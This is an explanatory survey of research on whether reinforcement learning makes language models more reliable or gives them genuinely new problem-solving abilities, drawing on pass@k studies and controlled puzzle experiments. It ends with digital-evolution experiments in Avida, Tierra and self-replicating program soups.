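Even where small improvements are available, a population can take an infeasible amount of time to reach a local peak, meaning a genome that no single mutation improves. Artem Kaznatcheev showed this in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019). Biologists had usually assumed that a population soon reaches a local peak, and worried that a higher one might exist elsewhere.

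The cause is epistasis, meaning that the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. A mutation that helps now may become harmful after another change, then helpful again after a third. The population may therefore have to make and undo the same changes many times, and the number of uphill steps can grow exponentially with the number of genes. Kaznatcheev proved that this can happen even on some landscapes with a single peak, if each beneficial mutation spreads through the population before the next appears. On some more rugged landscapes, no evolutionary process can find a local peak efficiently if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true.

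These worst-case results prove that hard landscapes exist, but how common such landscapes are in nature is an open empirical question. The results also matter less for machine learning than they might seem to, because engineers only need a network to reach a good enough score, which may happen long before it reaches an exact peak.

### What the base model has to know already

Language models start reinforcement learning with a large advantage over random guessing. If pre-training raises the chance of getting each step right from 10 per cent to 80 per cent, the model completes all ten steps about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). The expected number of attempts needed for one success falls from 10¹⁰ to about nine. A model's coverage is the probability it assigns to correct solutions before further training, and several recent theorems concern how much coverage reinforcement learning needs.

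*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) measures coverage with a coefficient, defined as the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the best policy to its probability under the base model. If the best policy always gives one particular answer and the base model gives it once in a million attempts, the coefficient is a million. The coefficient is roughly the number of answers one must draw from the base model to get a good one.

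"Best" here means the highest reward after a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty limits the coefficient to at most exp(R/β), where R is the range of rewards and β is the strength of the penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000. A strong penalty therefore makes the search easier by ruling out any target far from the base model.

The main theorem is a lower bound. In the worst case, an algorithm must either check the reward of a sizeable fraction of all possible answers or draw a number of samples that grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient, up to a limit that depends on the penalty and the number of adjustable parameters. The proof uses a problem in which a single good answer is hidden among many. The algorithm may adjust the model's parameters and sample from the adjusted model, but this hardly helps unless the adjustment already points almost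 exactly in the right direction. The number of attempts needed to find that direction by trial grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The alternative is to keep sampling from the base model until the answer appears.

The bound applies to computation, not to the number of reward checks. Algorithms exist that need few checks even when coverage is poor, but nobody knows how to run them efficiently. The distinction matters when each check takes a lot of work, as when a person has to read a proof. Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm that samples many answers from the base model and requests rewards only for those that differ enough from the ones already scored. It needs few checks, and the amount of sampling it does is polynomial in the coverage coefficient.

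Sampling can take much less computation if the algorithm can return to a partial answer and try different continuations. Under an additional assumption about the form of the best policy, the relevant coefficient is the one for a single step, which is 10 in the ten-step task, compared with 10¹⁰ for the whole answer. All of these results are for a simplified model in which training adjusts only a final linear layer on top of fixed features, so they may not carry over to training that changes a whole network.

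### Where coverage comes from

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why predicting the next token tends to produce good coverage. For a prompt x and an answer y drawn from the training distribution π, they define the coverage profile of a trained model π̂ as

Cov_N = P[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ]

This is the share of answers that the model makes at least N times less likely than the training distribution does, so lower is better. Suppose an answer has a probability of 1 in 10 in the training distribution but only 1 in 1,000 in the model. The ratio is 100, so the answer counts as a failure for N = 50 but not for N = 200. They prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for the success of best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

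The usual training loss can be a poor guide to how many cases a model covers. It averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a few extremely unlikely answers can dominate it. Suppose an event happens once in 1,000 cases and a very simple model estimates its probability from 500 observations. There is about a 61 per cent chance that the event never appears, in which case the model gives it a probability of zero. The average log ratio is then infinite, even though the model misses only 0.1 per cent of cases.

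Chen and colleagues prove that this happens much more generally. For a model that fits its training data as well as possible, the bound on Cov_N shrinks as the data grow and does not depend explicitly on the length of the answers, even though the excess loss over a whole answer can grow in proportion to its length. They also trained models on a graph-reasoning task and found that the fit to the data kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted success better than fit did.

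The theorem depends on the training distribution already containing good answers to the task with reasonable probability, so it explains how a model inherits an ability from text but not how it could gain one the text lacks. It also assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the training distribution exactly. Ordinary gradient training doesn't always do as well as the best-fitting model. In one of the paper's constructions, its coverage gets worse as answers get longer, although rescaling the gradients fixes this. Nobody can measure a real model's coverage profile directly, because the true distribution behind its training text is unknown.

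### Whether training can leave the base model's support

A stronger claim is that reinforcement learning can't make a language model produce answers outside its support, the set of answers with a probability above zero. This would follow from the replicator equation if training only reweighted answers already in the support.

But a language model's support contains practically everything, because a function called softmax turns the model's scores for possible next tokens into probabilities proportional to their exponentials, which are never zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that the support therefore includes every finite answer the generation rules allow, so the claim is true but rules out none of them. However, many programs discard the least likely tokens when they generate text, and an answer that needs one of those tokens can't appear until the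 weights change.

The practical limit is the number of samples required. If a correct answer has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, a program that makes sixteen attempts per group will need about 600 million groups, on average, to produce one success.

Wu and colleagues therefore define access relative to a number of attempts. If a model solves a question with probability s per attempt, it solves it at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. Even after 8,192 failures in a row, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the success rate is about one in 2,700. A solution that seems new after training may be one the model could already produce, but too rarely for anyone to notice.

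They also analyse an idealised update that multiplies the weight of every correct answer by the same factor w. If correct answers start with a total probability of c, they end with

c′ = wc / (1 − c + wc)

This is the replicator equation with a fitness of w for correct answers and 1 for the rest. With c = 0.001 and w = 1,000, the model goes from almost never solving the question to solving it half the time, without gaining any new answers. The relative probabilities of different correct answers stay the same, and pass@k can't fall for any k. Yet in the experiments described in the next section, the trained models lost more solvable questions than they gained. Real training must therefore differ from the ideal update, and limited sampling and shared weights are two likely reasons.

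Shared weights also allow training to reach answers it has never sampled. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, write the policy gradient with an advantage A, the amount by which answer y beat a baseline, in place of the raw reward. For a small step of size η, the effect on a different answer y′ is approximately

Δ log π(y′) ≈ η · A · ∇log π(y) · ∇log π(y′)

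The last two factors are vectors, and their product measures how much the two answers depend on the same weights in the same way. Rewarding y makes y′ more likely if the product is positive, even if y′ has never appeared, and less likely if it is negative. The negative case is one way a model could lose a correct answer.

The ten-step task shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that every step uses the same skill, which the model applies correctly one time in ten, and that some problems have only two steps. The model solves a two-step problem about once in 100 attempts, so training can begin. If practice on these problems raises the success rate per step to 90 per cent, the model will solve ten-step problems about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Before training, it would have needed about 10¹⁰ attempts to solve one, and the training included no ten-step solutions.

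This is consistent with the lower bound of Foster and colleagues. Their simplified model also has shared parameters, but the proof uses a problem in which rewards for other answers give almost no information about the hidden one. The problem resembles parity, where a nearly correct answer scores no better than a random guess. The two-step example assumes the opposite, that the skill transfers completely. Most real tasks probably fall in between, and none of these theorems shows how much transfer to expect from a particular model.

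## Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new capabilities

Reinforcement learning reliably raises language models' scores on tests with checkable answers. Researchers disagree about whether the trained models can do anything their base models could not, and part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new capability.

### Four meanings of "new"

People use the phrase "new capability" for four changes. A model may become more reliable at something it could already do, such as solving a type of equation 95 per cent of the time instead of 30. It may start producing solutions that used to be too rare for anyone to find by sampling. A proof that a base model writes once in ten million attempts is useless in practice, so a model that writes it once in ten attempts has gained something important, even if nothing in the proof is original. A model may also combine existing skills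 into a procedure it practically never used before, as when someone who can measure lengths and add numbers works out the perimeter of a field. Or it may start using a basic operation that it lacked.

These changes overlap because a combination of known skills usually had some tiny probability in the base model. The same solution can therefore count both as one that was once too rare to show up and as a new combination. Counting solved problems can show that a model has become more reliable, but not how it builds its solutions. To find that out, researchers need to know what the base model had learned, which nobody fully knows for a model pre-trained on trillions of tokens.

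### Sudden jumps in a score

A model's score can jump even when its underlying ability improves steadily. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models scored close to chance and models above a certain size did much better. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring rule causes many of these jumps. If a ten-digit answer counts as correct only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right 60 per cent of the time scores 0.6 per cent. At 80 per cent per digit it scores 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent it scores 60 per cent. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic tasks, the jumps became smooth curves.

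The all-or-nothing score still matters to anyone who needs a completely correct answer, such as a working program or a valid proof. But a sudden rise in this score is weak evidence that the model suddenly learned something.

Grokking is an improvement on examples outside the training set that comes long after a network has mastered the training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues described it in 2022, after training small networks on arithmetic tables with some entries missing. In one run, the network learned the visible entries almost perfectly within a thousand steps but needed close to a million to get the missing ones right. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers and keep only the remainder after division. It used a general method based on trigonometry, parts of which had developed gradually while its score on unseen examples was still flat.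 A network can therefore be learning while its score is flat, and a short training run can end before an ability shows up in the score.

### One attempt or a thousand

Which of two models scores higher can depend on how many attempts they get. Suppose a test has two problems. On each attempt, the base model solves them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.001, and the trained model with probabilities 0.95 and 0. The table shows pass@k, the average chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts.

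| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.475 |
| 16 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 1,024 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

With one attempt, the trained model scores about three times as high as the base model. The base model overtakes it at 13 attempts and is well ahead at 1,024, because with that many attempts it has a 64 per cent chance of solving the harder problem at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴). Training has made the model more reliable on the easier problem but left it unable to solve the harder one.

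No number of failures in a real test can prove that a model's success probability is zero, and a correct answer can be a lucky guess. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a popular test for these models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. With 1,024 random guesses, the chance of getting a given problem right at least once is about 64 per cent, the same as the base model's success rate on the harder problem above. Comparisons at large k are therefore hard to interpret unless somebody also checks the reasoning.

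### Evidence that training narrows what a model can solve

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same reversal in real models. They compared base models with 7 to 32 billion weights with versions that other groups had trained with RLVR. On six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, Minerva, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. When the researchers trained a model themselves, its single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 fell as training went on.

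Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on seven AIME problems that it solved at least once but in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. Leaving out one ambiguous case, five of the other six had at least one sound solution. They found the same pattern on programming problems, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

They went further and argued that the trained models' lines of reasoning already exist in the base models. For this they used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

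PPL = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(yₜ | earlier text))

T is the number of tokens and yₜ is the token at position t. If a model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. Under the base model, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the most typical of the base model's own solutions. This result comes from only two AIME problems, and an average over tokens can hide one decisive step. If a solution of 1,000 tokens contains a single token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4 per cent. The test therefore can't rule out that training has made a rare and important step common.

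Distillation, in which a small model trains on worked solutions from a stronger one, had a different effect. Yue and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion weights that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had distilled from its much larger reasoning model R1. The distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. So the small network could hold more ability than ordinary RLVR had given it. But DeepSeek had trained R1 partly by reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show where R1's methods came from.

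The choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues trained the same model with six algorithms and found that the gap between its accuracy on one attempt and the base model's pass@256 was always between 42.6 and 43.9 points. Raising the number of attempts per training problem from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the base model still eventually outperformed the trained one. To test whether the trained models did worse because their output had become less varied, they increased its randomness to match the base model's. This made up only part of the shortfall.

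### Which problems a model loses

In the two-problem example, the trained model no longer solved the problem that the base model had solved once in a thousand attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) argues that this is typical. With eight attempts per problem, a solution with a probability of 0.01 is missing from 92 per cent of the groups of eight, so GRPO rarely learns from such problems. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the weights used for all problems, and the rare solution may disappear before the model has produced it often enough to be rewarded.

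To test this, Zhou trained a model with 7 billion weights on competition mathematics three times, with different random seeds. Average accuracy on one attempt rose from 10.2 to 25.1 per cent, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 69.1 to 68.3 per cent. This small overall fall seems to include larger losses on some problems. Pass@256 fell by 39 points on problems that the base model solved in fewer than 10 per cent of attempts but had a good chance of solving at least once in 256.

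The exact size of the loss is uncertain because two of the paper's tables conflict, unless they cover different sets of problems. One gives an average of 654 lost problems in this category, while the other gives only 201 across all categories. But all three runs showed losses of this kind.

Zhou also tried a remedy. If the base model failed a training problem in all eight attempts, Zhou removed the reward for that problem and penalised the model for moving away from the base model's answers. Accuracy on one attempt then reached 29.0 per cent and pass@256 reached 73.0 per cent, so much of the usual loss is avoidable. The remedy preserved rare solutions, but it produced almost no correct answers on problems that the base model had little chance of solving even in 256 attempts.

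Suqin Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, add a reason why most updates can't improve pass@256. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the benefit of a small increase in p is proportional to the derivative of pass@k:

d/dp [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] = k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

The derivative of pass@256 with respect to p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is about 198 when p is 0.001 and practically zero when p is 1/8. So once a model really solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, further practice on it adds almost nothing to pass@256. The practice still makes the model more likely to repeat the solutions it already produces most often, which can harm its performance on other problems.

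Researchers trained a mathematics model with 7 billion weights on about 7,500 problems, going through the full set 20 times. The share of problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16 per cent at the start to 64 per cent by the end, so most of the training went on problems it had nearly mastered. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average accuracy on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. At least in this setup, much of the narrowing in the range of problems the model could solve came from training for too long on the same material.

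Part of the early gain in accuracy in these experiments is probably better presentation, because RLVR rewards the expected format along with the mathematics. When Suqin Yuan and colleagues accepted any correct answer that the base model had marked as an answer, wherever it appeared in the response, the model's scores rose on every benchmark. It had sometimes found the right answer without presenting it in the expected way.

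### Evidence that training builds new procedures

A fall in pass@256 doesn't rule out new abilities, because a model can learn to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve a larger number of others. Researchers can look for gains more directly by building an artificial task and controlling what the model has learned before reinforcement learning starts.

Lifan Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, did this with functions that transform strings of letters. For example, if f reverses a string and g repeats its last letter, applying f and then g turns "cat" into "tac" and then "tacc". They made sure the model had learned the individual functions before reinforcement learning began. After reinforcement learning on combined functions, the model could handle pairs it had not seen together and chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to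 a different task where the model had never practised combinations, provided it already knew that task's basic functions. Ordinary next-token training on the same data produced neither result.

This is good evidence for a new combination of known skills. But the experiment started from a large pre-trained model, which had probably seen many other examples of applying one operation after another. Reinforcement learning may have brought out a general habit of combining operations that the model had already learned from text.

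Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by pre-training a small model from scratch. Their task is a puzzle with rules for replacing letters. For example, if "b" can expand to "dff", "c" to "ae", and "a" to "bc", then running the rules backwards reduces "dffae" to "bae", then to "bc", and finally to "a". In pre-training, the model saw long random sequences of single expansions and contractions. In reinforcement learning, it had to reduce a long string to one target letter, and earned a reward only if the format was correct and the last letter was right.

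The model had only 256 tokens for each answer, and the researchers made many problems too long to solve one rule at a time within this limit. The pre-trained model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels, even in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts by developing shortcuts that nobody had demonstrated or asked for. Some shortcuts did several contractions in one step, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", and others made two independent contractions at once. The model first got better at single contractions, and the shortcuts started to become common only after about 5,000 training rounds.

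Training on successful attempts alone worked less well. That method copies everything in a successful answer, including invalid steps that happened not to spoil the result. GRPO also learns from failures. Suppose that n of G attempts succeed, and that a certain step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that GRPO favours or discourages the step according to the sign of

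k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

For example, if two of four attempts succeed and an invalid step appears in one success and both failures, the share of successes containing the step minus the share of failures containing it is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so GRPO makes the step less likely. Training on successes alone would make it more likely. GRPO's comparison is a crude form of credit assignment, but it was enough to favour valid shortcuts over invalid ones.

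The result depended heavily on pre-training. The shortcuts never became common when contractions were rare in the pre-training sequences, or when they were more frequent but seldom came one after another. The model apparently needed pre-training on short runs of contractions before reinforcement learning could compress them into one step.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment on simplifying logic circuits, using Qwen3-4B, a pre-trained language model with four billion weights. They replaced the names of the logical operations with arbitrary symbols and taught the model only to remove one gate at a time. The model then solved 39 of 40 circuits that could be simplified this way within the token limit, but it rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 longer circuits within 16 attempts, and every solution used a valid shortcut.

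Some shortcuts worked as general rules. The table shows how often the trained model applied each rule correctly where it was relevant. X and Y can be any expressions, ⊕ means "one or the other but not both", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not".

| Shortcut | Needed during reinforcement learning | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | yes | 22 of 22 |
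| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | no | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | no | 0 of 11 |

The first three shortcuts all replace part of the expression with a constant, so the third is a natural extension of the other two. The fourth works differently, and the model never used it, even though it is a standard law of logic found in many textbooks. A model that was recalling textbook rules would probably have used the fourth as well, so its absence suggests that the model built the other shortcuts from what it had practised, and also shows how narrow the transfer was.

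With a higher token limit, the starting model may well have been able to simplify the longer circuits one gate at a time. Training gave it a shorter procedure made from steps it already knew. This is a useful ability, and nobody specified the procedure, but it is not evidence of a new basic operation.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence across a broader range of tasks. In *ProRL*, they trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed at every number of attempts tested. The gains tended to be largest on tasks where the starting model was weakest. However, the starting model was itself distilled from DeepSeek's R1, so it may already have had useful skills that it rarely applied to these puzzles. Wu and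 colleagues, whose paper shares four authors with *ProRL*, later tested a model trained in this way alongside others and found that the trained models had generally lost the ability to solve more questions than they had gained.

### Why the studies disagree

Most of the studies that found narrowing used mathematics or code, which base models have already seen a lot of, while those that found new procedures mostly used unfamiliar puzzles. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They argue that reinforcement learning usually keeps a model close to its base model, so it mainly improves what the base model already does well. Training on hard problems can move the model further from the base model and add abilities, but the model then starts to forget how to solve easier problems. This forgetting outweighs the gains on familiar tests,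 but matters less on unfamiliar ones, where the base model had little ability to lose.

The first test used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. It was pre-trained on data in which some digits were common and others rare, then trained using GRPO with a reward for naming the right digit. Training on the common digits reduced pass@k. Training on the rare digits raised it at first, but it fell again as the network forgot the common ones. When the network started with random weights, pass@k did not fall. Even a random network gets enough rewards to learn from, because a guess among ten digits is right about one time in ten. A language model is much less likely to write a correct long proof by chance.

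For language models, they measured how close training stays to the base model. If training changes the weights from θ₀ to θ and the change is small enough, the model's output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

This approximation fixes the gradient at its value in the base model. When it works well, the model is mostly using its existing internal features with different strengths and has not developed new ones. The approximation was checked with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The divergence was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained on worked solutions.

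This contrast doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The models trained on worked solutions had different data and probably much more of it, and longer training of any kind would probably change a model more.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a model with 3 billion weights on easy problems, hard problems or a full mixture. The table shows pass@128 on three mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

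| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| full mixture | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on hard problems clearly did less damage than training on the others, but the evidence that it added anything is weak. The gain of 0.2 points on MATH-500 is about one problem, and on Minerva the trained model still scored below the base model. As training on hard problems continued from 512 to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell, but it kept rising on the problems that the base model had never solved. The paper's explanation predicts this, although counting only problems with no earlier success exaggerates the gains. A problem that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts has a 12 per cent chance of being solved in a fresh set of 128, even if training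 has changed nothing.

Experiments by Suqin Yuan and colleagues support the same conclusion. In one version, they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Every attempt received a negative reward, so training could only make the sampled wrong answers less likely. Yet pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks, while training on problems with more successes tended to lower it. This is stronger evidence than a count of newly solved problems, because it compares performance on whole benchmarks. The result also shows that training on a group of failed attempts can help if the algorithm penalises all of them, whereas GRPO would ignore such a group.

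They then built a method that concentrates training on problems with few or no successes. On AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 from 53.3 per cent to 63.3, a gain of only three problems out of 30. The method is a worse choice when the first answer has to be right. On OlympiadBench, its accuracy on one attempt was 37.1 per cent, compared with 39.6 for GRPO.

#### Adding a few examples from a teacher

If a model never solves a problem, researchers can also show it how. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave five models with 7 or 8 billion weights a small number of worked solutions before reinforcement learning. They first had each model attempt every training problem 256 times to measure how difficult the problem was for that model. They then picked ten problems that the model rarely solved and ten that were slightly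 too hard for it, trained it on a teacher model's solutions to these, and ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They did this three times.

The curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The five base models had left 538 problems unsolved between them. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these, and the total number unsolved fell to 350, which implies that about 38 previously solved problems became unsolved. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce so many more gains than losses.

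It is less clear what the models learned. One of the starting models, a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, scored 0 per cent on AIME 2024 with one attempt, although DeepSeek had reported about 86 per cent for the same model. Such a large difference suggests that the test conditions, perhaps a limit on answer length, lowered the model's score, so some of the improvement may come from learning to finish an answer under those conditions. Ordinary RLVR also did better than the curriculum on two of the three tests for Qwen3-8B at 256 attempts. The method includes a teacher's solutions, so the experiment can't show what reinforcement learning would have achieved alone.

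#### Looking inside the model

Another way to test the explanation is to look for changes in a model's internal activity. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined 13 versions of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, saved at different points in its RLVR training. They planted arithmetic mistakes in the model's worked solutions to school mathematics problems, then trained a probe to detect the mistakes. The probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. A perfect probe would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5.

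For one kind of mistake, the probe scored between 0.80 and 0.84 on all 13 versions, with no clear trend, and the results for two other kinds were similarly flat. A different probe distinguished early versions of the model from late ones with a score of 0.93 when it used activity at the final answer, but it was close to chance at the intermediate steps. Over the same period, the model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent. Training therefore seems to have changed how this model produces a final answer more than how it represents arithmetic mistakes.

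The conclusion in the paper's title is much broader than its evidence. The results fit the idea that reinforcement learning stays close to the base model, but they cover only one small model on an easy and familiar task. The first saved version had already had 200 steps of training, so the probes would have missed any earlier change. Probes also show only that information is present, and the model might have become better at using it. Pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent, a difference of only three problems in a sample of 128.

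The experiments support Nguyen and colleagues' explanation reasonably well, but familiarity is probably not the only factor. The studies also differ in how long training lasts, which problems it includes, whether the algorithm learns from complete failures, and whether a teacher supplies examples. Reinforcement learning clearly makes models more reliable, and it can make very rare solutions common. In controlled tasks, it also teaches them to combine known steps into new procedures. None of these experiments shows a language model learning a basic operation from reward alone, without any trace of it in earlier training.

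### Open mathematical problems

In 2026, frontier models solved previously open mathematical problems. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes a well-documented case from January, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from Harmonic, together produced a proof about when one product of factorials divides another. The question goes back to the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof is written in Lean, a formal language in which a small, trusted program checks every step.

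The mathematician Terence Tao described the solution as more or less autonomous, after some feedback on a first attempt. The Lean check is very strong evidence that the proof is correct, but it doesn't show that the formal statement matches the question Erdős had in mind, which people had to reconstruct because his wording was unclear. It also can't show that the result is new. As far as Tao knew, nobody had published the same result, though people had found similar results with similar proofs. Checking for novelty requires a literature search because models can also retrieve old solutions. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved several open Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature.

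We can't tell from a proof, even a correct and original one, which stage of training made it possible. Pre-training may have supplied the techniques, since it includes a great deal of mathematics. Reinforcement learning may have made the model reliable enough to carry out a long argument, or taught it to combine techniques in a new way. Training on worked examples between the two stages may also have helped. The tools around the model may have helped too, because a system with a proof checker can make many attempts and keep the one that works. If a base model had a one in 100,000 chance of writing a particular proof on each attempt, a system that could make several hundred thousand attempts would probably find it without any reinforcement learning.

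To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the base model and the trained model the same problems, tools and number of attempts. They would also need to know what was in the training data and how many other open problems the system had tried and failed to solve. Outsiders can't do this for GPT-5.2 Pro, because OpenAI has released neither its base model nor its training data. A solved problem is also poor evidence of a new basic operation, since mathematicians often solve open problems by combining known techniques.

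## What simulated evolution and self-play have produced

A language model has already learned a great deal when reinforcement learning starts, so it is hard to tell how much of its later success is due to selection. Other experiments avoid this problem by starting with systems that have almost no ability, such as programs that can only copy themselves and game-playing networks that begin with random moves.

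### Evolving a hard function in Avida

Avida is a platform for studying evolution in small computer programs. Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created it in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. Each program is a list of simple instructions that copies itself, occasionally with errors, and the copies compete for space and processor time. A program with more processor time copies itself sooner, and researchers can award extra time for any computation they choose.

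In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida to study how selection can produce an ability that depends on many parts. They rewarded programs for performing nine logic functions, each of which takes one or two 32-digit strings of zeros and ones and outputs another. For the hardest function, EQU, the output must have a 1 wherever the two inputs match and a 0 wherever they differ. Only one of the 26 available instructions, "nand", does any logic. It gives 0 where both inputs are 1 and 1 everywhere else.

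| Functions | Fewest nand operations needed | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

Each population began with 3,600 identical copies of a handwritten ancestor that had 50 instructions, of which 15 handled copying and the rest did nothing. After about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations, 23 of 50 populations had evolved EQU. In another 50 populations, the researchers rewarded only EQU, and none evolved it, even though these populations produced more different genomes on average (21.5 million compared with 12.2 million). As in the ten-step task, selection can't favor partial progress when only complete success is rewarded.

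The simpler functions earned rewards in their own right, not as partial versions of EQU, and no particular one was essential. When the researchers stopped rewarding one or two of them, 34 per cent of populations still evolved EQU, including at least one population for each combination removed. One could object that rewarding useful intermediate functions made the problem easy. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires this. That is a good answer for biology, but in machine learning somebody has to supply the intermediate rewards or find a task that already has them.

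Avida records each program's full ancestry, which made it possible to check every mutation on the way to EQU. In one population, EQU appeared at the 111th mutational step, and 18 of the earlier steps had been harmful. Most of these did little damage, but the one immediately before EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. EQU disappeared when that mutation was reversed, so it depended on the mutation. A harmful mutation came immediately before EQU in five of the 23 successful populations, and in three of them EQU depended on it. Selection can therefore get past a step that lowers fitness, but only if the damaged program survives long enough to mutate again. In the population described above, only two programs ever had the damaged genome.

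Avida has also produced abilities less closely tied to the score. In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) put programs in environments where good decisions depended on past experience. One population evolved programs that counted their own steps, which improved fitness only indirectly.

### Replicators without a scoring rule

In Tierra, a simulation that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, programs competed for processor time and memory, so whatever copied itself fastest became common. Ray did not reward particular computations. He started Tierra with a handwritten replicator of 80 instructions, and its descendants came to include parasites of about 45 instructions, though no rule favoured them. The parasites had lost the code for copying and used a neighbour's copying code instead. They spread quickly while they had hosts, because a shorter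 program takes less time to copy.

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, also did without a handwritten ancestor. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. The programming language had ten instructions, including two that copy a byte from one place to another, and most byte values did nothing. The computer repeatedly picked two programs at random, joined them end to end, ran the result and split it again, so programs could overwrite themselves and each other. There was no fitness function. In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-replicating programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds.

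Random mutation did not seem to explain why replicators took over, because takeovers were about as common without it. Replicators in the initial random code also seemed unlikely to explain the takeovers, since only three of 1,000 short runs had one. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

Two of these researchers and three others have since weakened that conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a test that recognises a replicator as soon as it appears, before it has spread. They compared interacting programs with randomly generated ones, using a slightly different version of the language.

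| Source of programs | Programs tested per replicator found |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random, with about half the bytes being instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one more helpful byte value made common | 94,000 |

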